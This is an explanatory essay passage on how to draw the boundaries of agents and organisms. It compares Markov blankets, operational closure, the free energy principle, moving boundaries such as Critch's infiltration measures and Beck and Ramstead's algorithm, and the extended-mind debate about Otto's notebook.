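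Experiments can also help us find a blanket, since the equations behind a path blanket describe direct influences. But holding a variable fixed is different from knowing its value, as with the temperature of the fox's den. Kirchhoff and colleagues discuss two pendulums that hang from the same movable beam and gradually fall into step. They treat the beam as a Markov blanket, and correctly point out that the pendulums would no longer synchronise if we stopped the beam from moving. But this doesn't show that the beam is a blanket when it is free to move, because both pendulums push it, which makes it a collider, like the one-layer coat.

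Screening is also symmetric, so if the coat screens the animal from the weather, it screens the weather from the animal to the same extent. We could call the air the inside and the animal the outside, and the two layers would still be a blanket. Only the labels "sensory" and "active" would swap, because the layer that is sensory for the animal is active for the air. We can therefore use the statistics to find a boundary, but not to work out which side of it the agent is on.

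Dependence for survival is usually one-sided. The animal will die in the wrong weather, but the weather continues whether or not the animal is alive. One-way dependence also occurs between the parts of an organism. *Between pebbles and organisms* (van Es and Kirchhoff, 2021) shows this with a simplified cell, which it divides into metabolism, membrane production, and the regulation of what passes through the membrane. Metabolism enables membrane production, which enables regulation, which enables both metabolism and membrane production. Membrane production helps metabolism only indirectly, through regulation.

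Finally, a Markov blanket doesn't show whether a system is doing well or badly. Suppose the animal dies in its two-layer coat. Its heat production drops to zero and its core cools to the temperature of the air, but the equations for the layers don't change, so the corpse still has a blanket, just as the living animal did. On the operational criterion, a core temperature of 37 °C is good for the animal and 33 °C is not, because 33 °C is outside the viability range.

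Defenders of the free energy principle have tried to derive such a norm from probability. In van Es and Kirchhoff's account, we mark the range of states in which a system can stay intact. A living system is nearly always in that range, so the states inside it are probable and the states outside it are improbable. A system that avoids improbable states will therefore stay alive. This account describes a living animal reasonably well, but it relies on viability to decide which states are probable, rather than deriving viability from probability. If we kept recording our animal for years after its death, its most probable temperature would be that of the air. We leave those years out because we already know that the animal is dead.

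### The pebble problem

According to Friston's 2013 paper, any system that has a blanket and settled long-run statistics will appear to act to preserve its own structure. Van Es and Kirchhoff ask whether a theory based on this claim can say anything specific about life, since it seems to apply equally to a pebble. They suggest treating the molecules on a pebble's surface as sensory states, the molecules just beneath as active states, and the rest as internal states. A pebble also affects its surroundings, for example by diverting water or releasing heat absorbed during the day. The same problem arises in a later paper, *How do inner screens enable imaginative experience?*, which presents the principle as an explanation of why any "thing" that physically exists looks as if it infers the properties of its environment.

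Pebbles fail the operational test, however. Van Es and Kirchhoff consider four processes: the flow of water, the presence of other stones hard enough to wear the pebble down, the transport of the pebble, and its abrasion. Water enables transport, and water, transport, and the other stones all enable abrasion. Abrasion enables none of the others, so no chain of enabling returns to where it started, and the processes do not form a closed network.

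This comparison is not quite even, because all four of the pebble's processes move or shape it without holding it together, whereas the processes in the cell example keep the cell going. Van Es and Kirchhoff acknowledge the difference and reply that a pebble has no internal processes of the relevant kind. A better test would use the forces between its grains. The pebble would still fail, as a stone arch does, because its grains hold one another in place but do not make or repair one another. The grains are also not precarious, since one that breaks off still exists as a grain.

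Van Es and Kirchhoff also consider whether the free energy principle could exclude pebbles without borrowing from the operational approach. Requiring active states would not exclude them, because a pebble has active states. Another possible criterion is "information length", which they describe as roughly the size of the range of states that a system moves through. It is small for a pebble and large for an animal. But a beach of pebbles also has a blanket and can shift in a vast number of ways, so a large enough beach might match a bacterium. A third criterion could be that the system must exchange matter or energy with its surroundings to stay the same. This would exclude a pebble but not a candle flame, which is also lifeless.

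The pebble has a blanket but no operational boundary. The reverse would be true if our animal mended a one-layer coat. The coat would belong to the animal on the second and third operational versions, but it would not be a path blanket because it takes input from both sides. Similar problems are common in real bodies. For example, X-rays pass through the skin and damage cells deep inside, so a record of the skin's temperature and chemistry would not screen those cells off from the outside.

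Someone who favours blankets could reply that we left out some variables. The X-rays had to cross the skin, so we may get the blanket back if we also record the radiation at every point on the skin. Dividing the coat's one layer into two thinner ones would help in the same way. This is a good reply, but it makes the pebble problem worse. If we can record everything that happens in a thick enough shell, the shell will screen its inside from its outside wherever we put it, as it did around empty disks in the Gray–Scott model. So a short list of variables leaves many living things without a blanket at their edge, while a complete list gives one to them but also to every pebble and any patch of empty water.

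### Adding a model of the future

Kirchhoff and colleagues wanted to keep Markov blankets while explaining why a pendulum is not autonomous. Their explanation uses active inference, the part of the free energy theory that deals with action. Active inference describes a system as if it held a model of its surroundings and acted to keep its sensory states probable under that model. Kirchhoff and colleagues accept that this description fits two pendulums on a beam, but call the pendulums' case "mere" active inference. In "adaptive" active inference, a system also compares the likely results of different actions and selects among them. For example, they imagine pendulums that could jump from beam to beam, searching for one whose tiny movements revealed another pendulum. A more natural example is an animal that can't swim and keeps away from a riverbank without falling in first.

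Our animal needs this ability too. It will die if it waits until its core starts to cool and then puts on a frozen coat, but it will live if it puts the coat on indoors because it is about to go out. This is a plausible difference between animals and pendulums. However, the difference comes from the animal's model of the future, not from its blanket, which could be the same in both cases. Adaptive active inference therefore helps with the question of agency but doesn't tell us which things belong to the agent.

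Kirchhoff and colleagues also claim that the presence of a Markov blanket gives operational closure a statistical formulation. If this means that having a blanket is enough for closure, the pebble and the unmended coat are counterexamples. Enactive critics add that the two ideas are about different things, because a closed network produces the membrane that keeps it distinct from its surroundings, while variables can form a blanket whether or not anything in the system produced it. The critics also note that some of the processes that keep an organism distinct, such as immune responses, take place deep inside the body rather than at its surface.

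The water boatman shows how the two criteria can get mixed up. This insect breathes underwater from air bubbles held by tiny hairs on its abdomen. The bubbles can last a long time because more oxygen diffuses into them from the water as the insect uses it. Kirchhoff and colleagues conclude that the bubbles are part of the insect's Markov blanket because it could not minimise its free energy without them. But their argument is about what happens when the bubbles are removed, which is a good reason to count them as part of the agent on the loosest operational version. It may also be a reason to do so on the stricter versions, since the insect traps the bubbles and its breathing helps to refill them. To show that the bubbles are a blanket, we would have to show that they screen the insect's insides from the water.

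### Translating closure into statistics

Van Es and Kirchhoff try to express operational closure in terms of Markov blankets. They give each process in a cell its own blanket and put another around the whole network. If process A enables process B, A's active states largely determine B's sensory states. B's sensory states then have low surprise given A's active states, meaning that someone who knew what A was doing could predict B's input well. On this account, an operationally closed network is a set of blanketed processes that are tightly coupled in this way.

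Van Es and Kirchhoff find several problems with their own proposal. A beach, like an organism, is a collection of blanketed things with a blanket around the whole, so nesting alone does not make a system alive. Coupling is mutual, but one process often enables another without being enabled in return. Two processes can also influence each other strongly by disrupting each other. Finally, the translation makes networks too fragile. If one process stops, its output becomes highly unusual, so the processes that depend on it receive surprising input and should stop as well, until the whole network collapses. Real organisms often survive the loss of a part because something else takes over. Van Es and Kirchhoff therefore claim to have captured only a limited version of autonomy, and they call for simulations to develop it further.

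The difficulty is that we can predict one thing from another that does not sustain it. If we put a thermometer inside our animal, we could predict its reading almost perfectly from the core temperature, but the core does not keep the thermometer in existence. We could try to improve the translation by asking what each process would do if we stopped another, but the operational criterion already uses that test. Even a perfect translation of closure and precariousness would also include the candle flame, unless it also required that lasting constraints maintain one another.

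Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, instead propose a division of labour between the enactive tradition and the free energy principle. They want to know how to build artificial agents with values and goals of their own. They accept that a statistical correlation between a system and its environment does not make anything matter to the system. They use the enactive account to explain what does: an organism has something at stake because it will fall apart if it stops producing itself. In their view, the free energy principle contributes mathematics for modelling such a system. They cite the example of a simulated bacterium that learned to swim towards food by minimising its expected future free energy.

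Because a robot with a metabolism is hard to build, Kiverstein and colleagues concentrate on patterns of behaviour that sustain themselves, which they call sensorimotor autonomy. A habit would be a simple example, if carrying it out helps maintain the conditions for repeating it. This extends the operational idea beyond survival in the strict sense. It also changes what the norm protects, because a habit can persist even when it is bad for the organism.

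### Does the theory leave room for history?

Kiverstein and colleagues discuss an objection that would undermine their division of labour. According to critics, the free energy principle describes organisms as systems that settle into a steady state. But organisms go through embryonic development, metamorphosis and the learning of new skills, which change what they can do as well as which state they are in. The critics argue that an organism's history shapes what it becomes, while a system that returns to its steady state retains no trace of its history.

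When the animal puts on the coat, two new variables start to matter, and the steady loss falls from 0.5 to 0.1 of the temperature difference. If the animal wears the coat every winter and takes it off every summer, we could treat the whole cycle as one steady pattern that includes the coat variables from the start. Enactive critics accept that this approach might work for switches between routine activities. It doesn't work for the winter when an animal first discovers it can wear a coat, because the earlier record contains no such pattern.

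Kiverstein and colleagues answer that a system can be metastable, meaning that it forms temporary patterns and breaks them up without settling into one. They think that systems engaged in adaptive active inference will tend to behave this way, and that this would allow the past to influence learning. To their knowledge, nobody has yet built the formal models. Metastability seems a good answer to the objection that a steady state forbids lasting changes in activity. It may not answer the objection about new variables, since a system can keep moving between temporary patterns while its set of possible patterns stays the same.

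Path blankets avoid part of this objection because they don't require a steady state. A path blanket can exist during a walk into the snow, or during an illness from which the animal never recovers. But we have to name the internal, external and blanket variables before we can test for a path blanket, so we still need to explain how new variables enter the list.

Kiverstein and colleagues also consider the objection that the mathematics suits only systems that affect their surroundings as much as their surroundings affect them. An agent is supposed to regulate this relationship, which makes it asymmetric. Like the objection from history, this one is stronger for some kinds of blanket than for others. It is a serious problem for steady-state blankets, which asymmetric coupling tends to destroy, but path blankets can exist under such coupling. The two-layer coat is a path blanket even though,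 in our model, the air affects the animal and the animal doesn't affect the air.

### Starting from the organisation

The philosopher Kathryn Nave goes further in her book *A Drive to Survive* (2025). New Books Network's *Kathryn Nave, "A Drive to Survive"* summarises her as arguing that the free energy framework is inadequate for organisms because organisms are inherently unstable and continually produce themselves through metabolism. On this view, the theory wrongly treats survival as keeping to the same most likely pattern of activity, which a pebble does better than any animal. In The Transmitter's *Is our intelligence rooted in how living organisms are organized?*, Nave looks to closure of constraints for a better account.

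Her criticism is strong against the claim that a blanket and a steady pattern explain what it is to be alive, but it does not show that blankets are useless for describing a living thing once we have found it. Our animal's metabolism explains why it needs to stay warm, while the layers of its coat show precisely how the weather reaches it.

López-Díaz and Gershenson combine the criteria by starting with organisation and treating Markov blankets and active inference as derived modelling tools. They do this because probabilistic descriptions cannot by themselves identify which systems produce their own boundaries, a point for which they cite Nave. They call a system autonomous if it regenerates its own constraints while remaining open to matter, and an agent if it also adjusts its relation to the environment in anticipation of what may happen. The strongest condition, open-endedness, requires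 the system to rebuild the variables and norms that determine its future viability.

Their account excludes the pebble at the first step, because a pebble regenerates nothing. It also includes history, by representing an organisation as a network of probabilities that change with context and past interactions. The theory is still largely a research programme. López-Díaz and Gershenson accept that a diagram of causal roles only identifies candidates, and that finding out whether a real organism fits the diagram takes evidence from materials, timing and interventions.

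This combination is the most promising, mainly because it does not require a blanket to provide closure, but it gives up the idea that both criteria identify the same boundary. An animal that wears a coat without mending it would end at its skin or fur, because its self-maintaining structures extend no further. But in a model of how the cold affects the animal, the blanket would be a few centimetres further out, in the two layers of the coat.

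## What happens when the boundary moves or changes its material?

The model of the animal with a coat used one variable for the animal's core temperature, whether the animal was indoors or out in the snow. We could define the variable this way because we already knew what the animal was. A physicist might prefer variables tied to places, such as the temperature at one spot in the doorway. Each of these variables describes the animal only while the animal is at that spot. A boundary built from them has to move with the animal, and we need a reason to say that the boundaries before and after the move belong to the same animal.

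### An agent that can go either way

In 2023 Abram Demski published an argument by Sam Eisenstat that Markov blankets cannot follow most agents through space. The argument starts with a Bayesian network in which each node is the physical state of a small region at one time. A blanket is a set of these nodes, which we must choose using the network's probabilities before we know what will happen. This works for a stone rolling down a known slope, because we can identify the regions along its path in advance.

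*Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* gives the example of a grasshopper that hops in one of two directions, depending on what it senses. Suppose it hops away from shadows, and shadows are equally likely to fall on its left or right. If we draw the blanket around both landing places, one of them will contain only air, and if we draw it around just one, we will miss the grasshopper half the time. The problem grows with every hop. After ten hops along a wall, each a metre to the left or right, the grasshopper could be in any of 11 places. In an open field, where it can hop north, south, east or west, it could be in any of 121.

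We can't solve this by waiting to see which way the grasshopper goes, because a blanket depends on the probabilities in a model, not on a single outcome. Demski adds that if we knew the value of every variable, there would be nothing left to learn about any of them, so every set of nodes would count as a blanket.

If we instead gave the grasshopper its own node at each moment, wherever it was, we would already have to know which part of the world is the grasshopper, so the blanket would no longer help us find it. This approach fails the fifth test for a criterion because it relies on someone having located the agent. A fixed set of nodes fails the second test, which requires a criterion to follow an agent whose interface changes.

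Biehl had made a similar point in his thesis. He imagines two identical aquariums with a different fish in each. The laws of physics are the same in both, so either fish could have been where the other is. Which regions a fish occupies therefore depends on what happens. This is different from merely moving. If a glider always took the same path, we could rename the cells at every step so that it seemed to stay still, but no single renaming works for something whose path varies. Biehl concludes that an entity cannot be a set of variables, and defines it instead as a pattern, meaning certain variables with certain values.

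### Blankets calculated from the whole state

John Wentworth, another researcher in agent foundations, replied that Eisenstat's argument rules out only blankets that are sets of nodes. A blanket can be any quantity that makes inside and outside independent, including one that we calculate from the state of the whole world. If w is that state and G(w) is the set of places where the grasshopper's surface is in that state, the blanket could be:

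B(w) = the values of w at the places in G(w)

The rule for calculating B never changes, but it uses the left landing place if the grasshopper went left and the right one if it went right. Demski accepted this and withdrew the general claim, saying the argument had needlessly assumed that a blanket must fit neatly into a causal model.

Wentworth then suggested, against his own reply, that if we know which function is the blanket, we presumably already know where the agent is. Demski disagreed, because someone can know that the temperature and light at the skin form a blanket without knowing where the skin is. Demski is right about position, since the function works whichever way the grasshopper hopped. But to write the function, we must be able to recognise a grasshopper's surface in any state of the world, and conditional independence doesn't give us a way to do this. Wentworth himself thought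 the simplest version of the idea lacked something about where the agent is. In an earlier comment on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, he had said blankets still seemed the right building block for things that move, though he had no full answer.

The function B also leaves out the grasshopper's position, which can matter. Suppose the grasshopper remembers which side the shadow was on, and its skin is equally warm at both landing places. Its skin temperature then doesn't screen its memory from the outside, because anyone who sees which landing place is empty can infer what the grasshopper remembers. We could restore the screening by adding position to the blanket, or by using a path blanket whose history includes the hop.

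Demski's remaining worry was about causes. In a causal network, arrows show which blanket variables carry influence inwards and which carry it outwards. A quantity calculated from the whole state has no arrows of its own, so we may no longer be able to say what the agent's inputs and outputs are. For example, an experimenter could raise the grasshopper's skin temperature to 30 °C by warming it with a lamp or by carrying it to a hotter spot. The two methods could affect its next hop differently, so "set the skin temperature to 30 °C" does not describe a single intervention. Someone else in the discussion suggested building a simpler causal model on top of the physical one, so that each intervention in the simple model matches one in the physical model. For the grasshopper, this would probably mean separate variables for position and temperature. The suggestion seems sensible, but we would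 still have to find the simpler model.

### Critch's state-dependent boundary

The mathematician Andrew Critch proposed a boundary with inputs and outputs in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022). He uses a function that divides the state of the world at each moment into four parts: the environment E, the system's interior or "viscera" V, an active boundary A that the viscera mainly control, and a passive boundary P that the environment mainly controls. The function must account for everything exactly once. The four parts need not be separate regions of space, so the boundary can be in different places in different states of the world.

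Critch then measures how much gets past the boundary in one time step. With a prime for values one step later, and I for conditional mutual information, the two leaks are:

infiltration = I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)

exfiltration = I(P′, E′ ; V | A, P, E)

Infiltration is high if someone who knows the whole state of the system could still predict its next state better by looking at the environment. X-rays that pass through the skin and damage cells inside would count as infiltration if they left no trace in the state of the skin. Exfiltration is the same in the other direction. A perfect boundary has neither, but Critch expects real boundaries to leak and calls his an approximate directed Markov blanket.

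If both leaks are zero, no boundary variable takes direct input from both sides, which is the main condition for a path blanket. A path blanket also requires the random disturbances on the two sides to be independent. If a single coin toss decided the next state of both the viscera and the environment, the two would always match, yet both leaks would be zero because neither side's next state would depend on the other's present state. Critch's causal diagram rules out such a coin, but his two measures would not detect it.

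The definition also includes self-maintenance. Critch describes the system with a decision rule, which predicts the next state of the viscera and active boundary from the present state of the system. To survive, the system has to act so that the rule continues to describe it. If the same rule still applies at a later stage, we have a reason to count that stage as the same agent. However, the definition doesn't include a method for finding the function that divides the world, so someone still has to supply that function.

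An agent can also survive a temporary opening in its boundary. Critch gives the example of two paramecia (single-celled organisms) opening up to exchange DNA. To judge a boundary over a lifetime, we have to combine the leaks at different moments, and he allows either an average or a maximum. Suppose a paramecium lets in one bit during one step out of a thousand and nothing during the rest. Its average infiltration is 0.001 bits per step, but its maximum is one bit. The average gives less weight to brief openings, which suits organisms that sometimes open up, but it could also understate a brief wound that kills.

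Scott Garrabrant, who works on related mathematics, agreed with much of this but doubted that we can divide a boundary neatly into active and passive parts, because both sides may control some of it. Critch replied that we could use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, to measure how much each side controls each feature. This would determine whether to label a feature active or passive, but the other side would still influence it. If the environment supplied 60% of the control and the viscera 40%, the feature would be labelled passive but would still be a collider, like the one-layer coat. Garrabrant also wanted to treat boundaries as features of the world rather than as sets of nodes, which is close to Wentworth's view.

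### Learning where the boundary is

Beck and Ramstead try to find a moving boundary from data by looking for the division that gives the simplest account of how the whole system changes. They use this criterion because they accept that having a blanket isn't enough to make something an object, since every element of a system has one at every moment. Requiring an object to keep the same parts doesn't solve the problem either, because it rules out flames but still allows any stretch of an unlit fuse.

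Their algorithm gives every element a label at each time step. The labels can change, but an element can't pass directly between inside and outside:

| Label now | Possible labels at the next step |
|---|---|
| External | External or boundary |
| Boundary | External, boundary or internal |
| Internal | Boundary or internal |

The algorithm also describes all the external elements together by a few numbers s, the boundary elements by b and the internal elements by z. Leaving out constant terms, these numbers change as follows, where each A is a table of strengths that the algorithm learns:

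s′ = A₁s + A₂b + noise

b′ = A₃s + A₄b + A₅z + noise

z′ = A₆b + A₇z + noise

Our observations of an element depend only on the numbers for its current label. The algorithm estimates the labels from the numbers, then the numbers from the labels, then adjusts the equations, and it repeats this cycle many times. Beck and Ramstead trained the model at least ten times on each system and kept the run with the highest score. The score is higher when the model fits the data well and lower when the model is more complicated than necessary.

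Because b takes input from both sides, it need not be a path blanket. The labels still avoid Eisenstat's problem, because the algorithm infers them separately for each recording. If the grasshopper hopped left in one recording and right in another, the algorithm could label different places as internal.

### A cradle, a fuse and a cell

Beck and Ramstead first tested the algorithm on a simulation of Newton's cradle, the toy in which five balls hang in a row and a ball swinging in at one end sends out a ball at the other. An older method based on forces picked out the middle ball whatever the cradle was doing. The new algorithm commonly produced one of two divisions. In the more common one, the swinging balls are the object, the nearly still balls are the environment, and balls become the boundary only briefly during a collision, so most of the time no ball has the boundary label. In the other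 division, the still balls are the boundary, a ball swinging on one side is the object, and a ball swinging on the other side is the environment.

Beck and Ramstead point out that people see Newton's cradle both as one pendulum and as two interacting sets of balls. These two divisions differ in what persists. When the left ball comes to rest and the right one swings out, one object has moved across under the first division, whereas under the second the two balls are on opposite sides of a boundary.

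The fuse is a better test of a moving boundary, because the flame travels while the fuse stays where it is. Beck and Ramstead trained the algorithm on 200 simulated flames, with the fuel, oxidiser and temperature recorded at 200 places and 800 moments. They did not tell it where the flame was. In the division that scored highest, the flame was the object, the front and back of the burning zone were the boundary, and the rest of the fuse was the environment. As the flame passed, each piece of fuse went from environment to boundary to object and back again. When one flame went out, the object disappeared from the labels. The algorithm sometimes settled on less sensible divisions, such as one in which the object was the burned fuse behind the flame, but these scored lower.

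The last test used Particle Lenia, a simulation in which particles attract and repel one another at different distances. A random soup of particles formed something like a cell with a nucleus and a membrane, and the membrane later grew rotating parts that looked like flagella. Beck and Ramstead allowed the algorithm up to 11 objects, and it used five: the disordered soup, the simple membrane, the complex membrane, the loose nucleus and the tight nucleus. The algorithm thus treated the membrane as a different object once its form changed, whereas a biologist would more likely say that one membrane had developed. The labels may still help describe the stages, but they don't show which stages belong to the same individual.

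Beck and Ramstead state that this version of the algorithm "cannot be relied upon for prediction". It treats the effects of nonlinear behaviour as noise, which makes things seem to spread out more than they do. It also changes the labels without regard to what the object is doing, so when the data stop, each element soon becomes equally likely to have any label. The algorithm can therefore mark where a flame was in a recording but can't predict where its edge will be next. This is awkward because Beck and Ramstead justify good labels by their usefulness for prediction, generalisation and data compression, and claim no deeper reality for the objects.

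### Why successive blankets count as one thing

Even a perfect boundary at every moment would not show that one agent had persisted. Biehl makes this objection to Friston's primordial soup, where the inside is always a group of eight subsystems. Friston gives no reason why the inside at one time and the inside at the next should be the same thing. If the links within one group of eight weakened while those within another strengthened, the inside could jump across the soup, and Friston's procedure would treat this as one continuous history.

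Beck and Ramstead's algorithm bans direct passage, which makes such jumps harder but does not solve the problem. In the cradle, the object moves from a ball on the left to a ball on the right without keeping any of its parts. It counts as one object because the model has a single set of numbers, z, for the whole recording. The model has only one set because the researchers specified one object in advance.

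Requiring successive stages to share most of their parts would exclude the jump in the soup and allow a glider, because three of a glider's five ON cells stay on at each step. But this requirement doesn't settle what happens when something splits into two equal halves, and it would count a slowly shifting heap of sand as one thing only because the sand moves slowly.

Biehl avoids having to match up successive stages by judging a whole pattern in space and time at once. Written as a formula, his condition that the parts make one another more probable is:

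P(rest of pattern | part) / P(rest of pattern) > 1

Suppose the chance of finding a grasshopper in a patch of grass is one in a thousand, but one in four if there was a grasshopper in a neighbouring patch a second ago. The earlier grasshopper then makes the later one 250 times more probable, so they are good candidates for parts of one entity. The stages don't need to resemble each other, so an insect that goes through metamorphosis could still count as one entity. But a mother grasshopper also makes her offspring more probable, so a family would seem to qualify too. Biehl leaves open whether entities may overlap. If they may, both the grasshopper and the family could count, but we would need some other reason to say which one is the individual.

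Operational closure offers such a reason. A later stage belongs to the same individual if the earlier stage produced or maintained it as part of a closed organisation. The jump in the soup fails this test because the old group of eight did not make or maintain the new one. The test is promising because it requires more than resemblance or a shared label. Material turnover, cell division and dormancy each pose a different problem for it.

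### Replacing the material

*Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on* (2022) argues that organisms do not have stable Markov blankets, because living systems continually destroy and regenerate their boundaries. This is right if a stable blanket must be made of the same molecules throughout. Turnover is less of a problem for a blanket that we calculate as a function of the whole state, since that function can describe the membrane's condition whatever the membrane is made of at the time. But the function does not explain why the membrane persists.

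Suppose a bacterium that is not dividing replaces 2% of its membrane every hour. After 100 hours only 13% of the original membrane is left, and after ten days less than 1%. On the closure account, this is still the same bacterium because its enzymes made the new material while the membrane kept the enzymes together. A whirlpool in a sink replaces its water much faster and keeps its shape just as well. But the whirlpool does nothing to maintain the basin and drain that channel its water. Turnover is therefore compatible with closure but isn't evidence of it.

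Turnover also raises a problem for Beck and Ramstead's ban on direct passage. An amoeba feeds by wrapping its membrane around a piece of food and pinching off a bubble inside itself. We can still call the food external while it is in the bubble, because membrane surrounds it and digested material enters the cell by crossing that membrane. But if the bubble bursts, the food ends up inside without ever having been part of the boundary. Closure depends only on what material does after it enters, not on how it enters.

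### One cell becomes two

When a bacterium divides, it copies its DNA, builds a wall across its middle and separates into two cells. The mother's organisation produced both daughters, and each daughter has its own closed organisation. Being produced in this way can't be enough to make a daughter the same individual as the mother. If it were, both daughters would be the same individual as the mother, and therefore as each other, yet one can die while the other lives.

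Closure does tell us roughly when one individual becomes two. Before the new wall is complete, enzymes and energy from each half of the cell help to maintain the other, so both halves belong to one strongly connected network. After the cells separate, neither helps to maintain the other, and there are two networks. A single-moment blanket would be a poor guide here. Suppose the mother cell had exactly 100 copies of a protein, split at random between the daughters. If one daughter has 57, the other must have 43, however much we know about the present state of the wall between them. This dependence comes from their shared past, as it did with the thin fox and the deep snow.

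The most natural conclusion is that the mother cell ends when it divides and two new individuals begin, even though nothing died. Some cells divide less evenly. A yeast cell grows a small bud that breaks away, and the larger cell carries on much as before, so the case that the mother survives is stronger. But the closure account gives no reason to prefer the larger cell, because the old organisation produced both. We would need another condition to choose between them, such as keeping most of the original constraints. Beck and Ramstead's algorithm also could not label the daughters separately if researchers allowed it only one object.

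A reader of *«Boundaries», Part 3a* raised the similar problem of how a theory of boundaries should treat a baby that grows inside its mother and only gradually becomes separate. Under closure, the foetus can have its own organisation long before it has an independent life. It depends on its mother for almost everything, but she would mostly survive without it, so they don't form one strongly connected network in the way that her heart and lungs do. The separation is not perfectly clean, because the placenta produces hormones that help to maintain the lining of the womb.

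### A dormant spore

Some bacteria form spores when food runs out. A spore has a tough coat and very little water in its core, and its metabolism has almost stopped. It can stay like this for years and start growing again when conditions improve. Most people would say the bacterium survived. But if its enzymes are no longer repairing anything, hardly any closure during those years connects the cell that went dormant with the cell that woke up.

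Beer met this problem in a simpler form in the Game of Life. His criterion requires the same relations between processes and components to recur, so, as Biehl explains, an entity whose closure lapses loses its identity even if it later recovers completely. Beer suggested two alternatives. The first is to require only the potential for closure, but then a series of disturbances might carry an entity far from its original organisation without ever ending it. The second is to say that an entity persists as long as it has closure of any sort, which would allow a blinker (a row of three cells that flips between horizontal and vertical) to become a glider. The spore would still lose its identity under the second alternative, because its closure has lapsed altogether.

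If we look for a closed loop over ten years, a spore counts as an individual, but so does a whole family of active bacteria. The spore's loop closes over that period because the cell builds the spore's coat, the coat protects the DNA and ribosomes, and these later rebuild a cell that can make new spores. But an active bacterium may divide many times in a day, so over ten years the loop that maintains its constraints runs through thousands of generations.

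It would be better to measure the gap by damage than by elapsed time. Suppose a spore wears out ten thousand times more slowly than an active cell. Ten years of dormancy then cause about as much wear as nine hours of activity. We can say that the individual persists as long as the cell could repair the damage once it restarted. This makes the potential for closure more precise and brings back Ashby's idea of limits. The condition of the spore's DNA, for example, has to stay in its viability range, even though almost nothing is actively keeping it there.

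The potential must also belong to the spore. A tube of purified bacterial DNA could in some sense become a bacterium again, but only if somebody supplied the ribosomes, enzymes and membrane. The spore already has the structures it needs and lacks only water, food and suitable conditions. This rule is reasonable, but it means that closure alone cannot show that an individual persists through dormancy. We also need to know what the spore would do under those conditions.

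A Markov blanket doesn't help us find out whether a dormant spore is alive, because a dead spore's coat may screen its inside from its surroundings as well as a living spore's coat does. A researcher can add water and nutrients and see whether the spore starts to grow, but this ends the dormancy. In practice she would have to wake some spores from a batch and use the result to estimate how many of the others were alive.

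## Is a tool part of the agent that uses it?

A bacterium makes its own membrane and, when food runs out, its own spore coat. People also rely on things they buy, borrow or find, and some philosophers argue that such things can become parts of the people who use them. Their best-known example is a notebook, which supports its owner's memory rather than a bodily need such as warmth or breathing.

### Otto's notebook

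Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, compare two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he always carries a notebook and writes down what he learns. He looks up the museum's address in it and walks there too. We would normally say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers think we should say the same of Otto before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what a stored memory does for her.

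Clark and Chalmers rely on a principle that later authors call parity. If something outside the head does a job that we would call thinking if it happened inside the head, it is part of the thinking. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, where players turn falling shapes to fit them into gaps. Turning a shape by 90° with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while turning it mentally takes about 1,000. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit. If an implant in the brain turned the image instead, we would count that as thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently.

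An opponent could say that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers reply that this adds an unnecessary step to explaining almost everything he does, since nobody explains Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory. They also imagine a twin who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards, but whose notebook lists the museum as being on 51st Street. The twin walks to 51st Street, so they conclude that the two men's beliefs differ because their notebooks do. This second argument is less persuasive, because the opponent can say that the beliefs differ only after the men read their notebooks.

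Clark and Chalmers don't think every useful object becomes part of its user, but they consider Otto's notebook a clear case because of four features. He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, he can get at the information easily, he trusts it automatically, and he wrote it down because he had accepted it as true. They are unsure whether the last feature is necessary. A guidebook that he consulted once would not qualify. Otto keeps his beliefs even when he can't read the notebook, such as in the shower or in the dark, because the information is usually there when he needs it. Inga likewise keeps her beliefs while she sleeps. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto himself is best understood as an organism together with some external resources.

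### Adams and Aizawa's objection

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse extended-mind theorists of the "coupling-constitution fallacy" of inferring that something is part of a mind because it interacts closely with one. In their example, a pencil does not think that 2 + 2 = 4 just because a mathematician is using it. They also point out that the nerves leading to a muscle are coupled to it but are not part of it.

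This objection is right that coupling to something doesn't make it part of the system, and the loosest operational version wrongly counted sugar as part of a bacterium for the same reason. But Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of the mind because it does the same job as a memory, and they require reliable coupling because the notebook couldn't do that job without it. Adams and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, deny that the main argument commits the fallacy, and Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, also defends the hypothesis. Adams and Maher still think we need to know when thinking spreads across a tightly coupled system. They suggest that the system must deal in meanings that it takes responsibility for as a whole.

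Adams and Aizawa argue that thinking must involve "nonderived content", which is content whose meaning doesn't come from social convention. A white flag can mean surrender because people agree that it does, but they can't agree on a meaning for a particular group of neurons, because they have no way to pick out the right ones. The words in Otto's notebook get their meaning from convention, so on this view the notebook by itself doesn't think. But Adams and Aizawa leave open how much of a cognitive process must have nonderived content. A process that runs through both Otto's brain and the page has some, so this condition alone doesn't exclude the page.

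So they also argue that brains process information differently from tools, and say that brains can recognise faces and use language while consumer electronics can't. These examples are out of date, since phones now recognise faces and computers handle language, though perhaps not the way a brain does.

Clark has a better reply. He imagines aliens who can store a scene in their brains as a fixed image, dot by dot, and later interpret it much as they would something they were seeing. The stored image does nothing until they retrieve it, like a page in Otto's notebook, yet we would call it part of their memory. If that is right, a store can belong to a mind even though it works quite differently from the rest of that mind. Adams and Aizawa would need to explain which differences matter, and they admit that psychology has no well-established theory of what makes a process cognitive.

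### Hohwy and Clark on blankets

In *The self-evidencing brain*, the philosopher Jakob Hohwy uses a theory of the brain to set the mind's boundary. He assumes that all the brain does is reduce the difference between the sensory input it predicts and the input it gets, either by revising its predictions or by acting to make them come true. The brain has to infer the outside causes of its input. Hohwy compares this to seeing a footprint in the snow and inferring that somebody walked past. That hypothesis explains the footprint, and the footprint is evidence for the hypothesis. On his account, the mind consists of the brain's model and the sensory states that provide its evidence. Hohwy treats sensory input and outgoing action signals as a Markov blanket and places the outgoing edge mainly in the spinal cord, so even Otto's legs are outside his mind.

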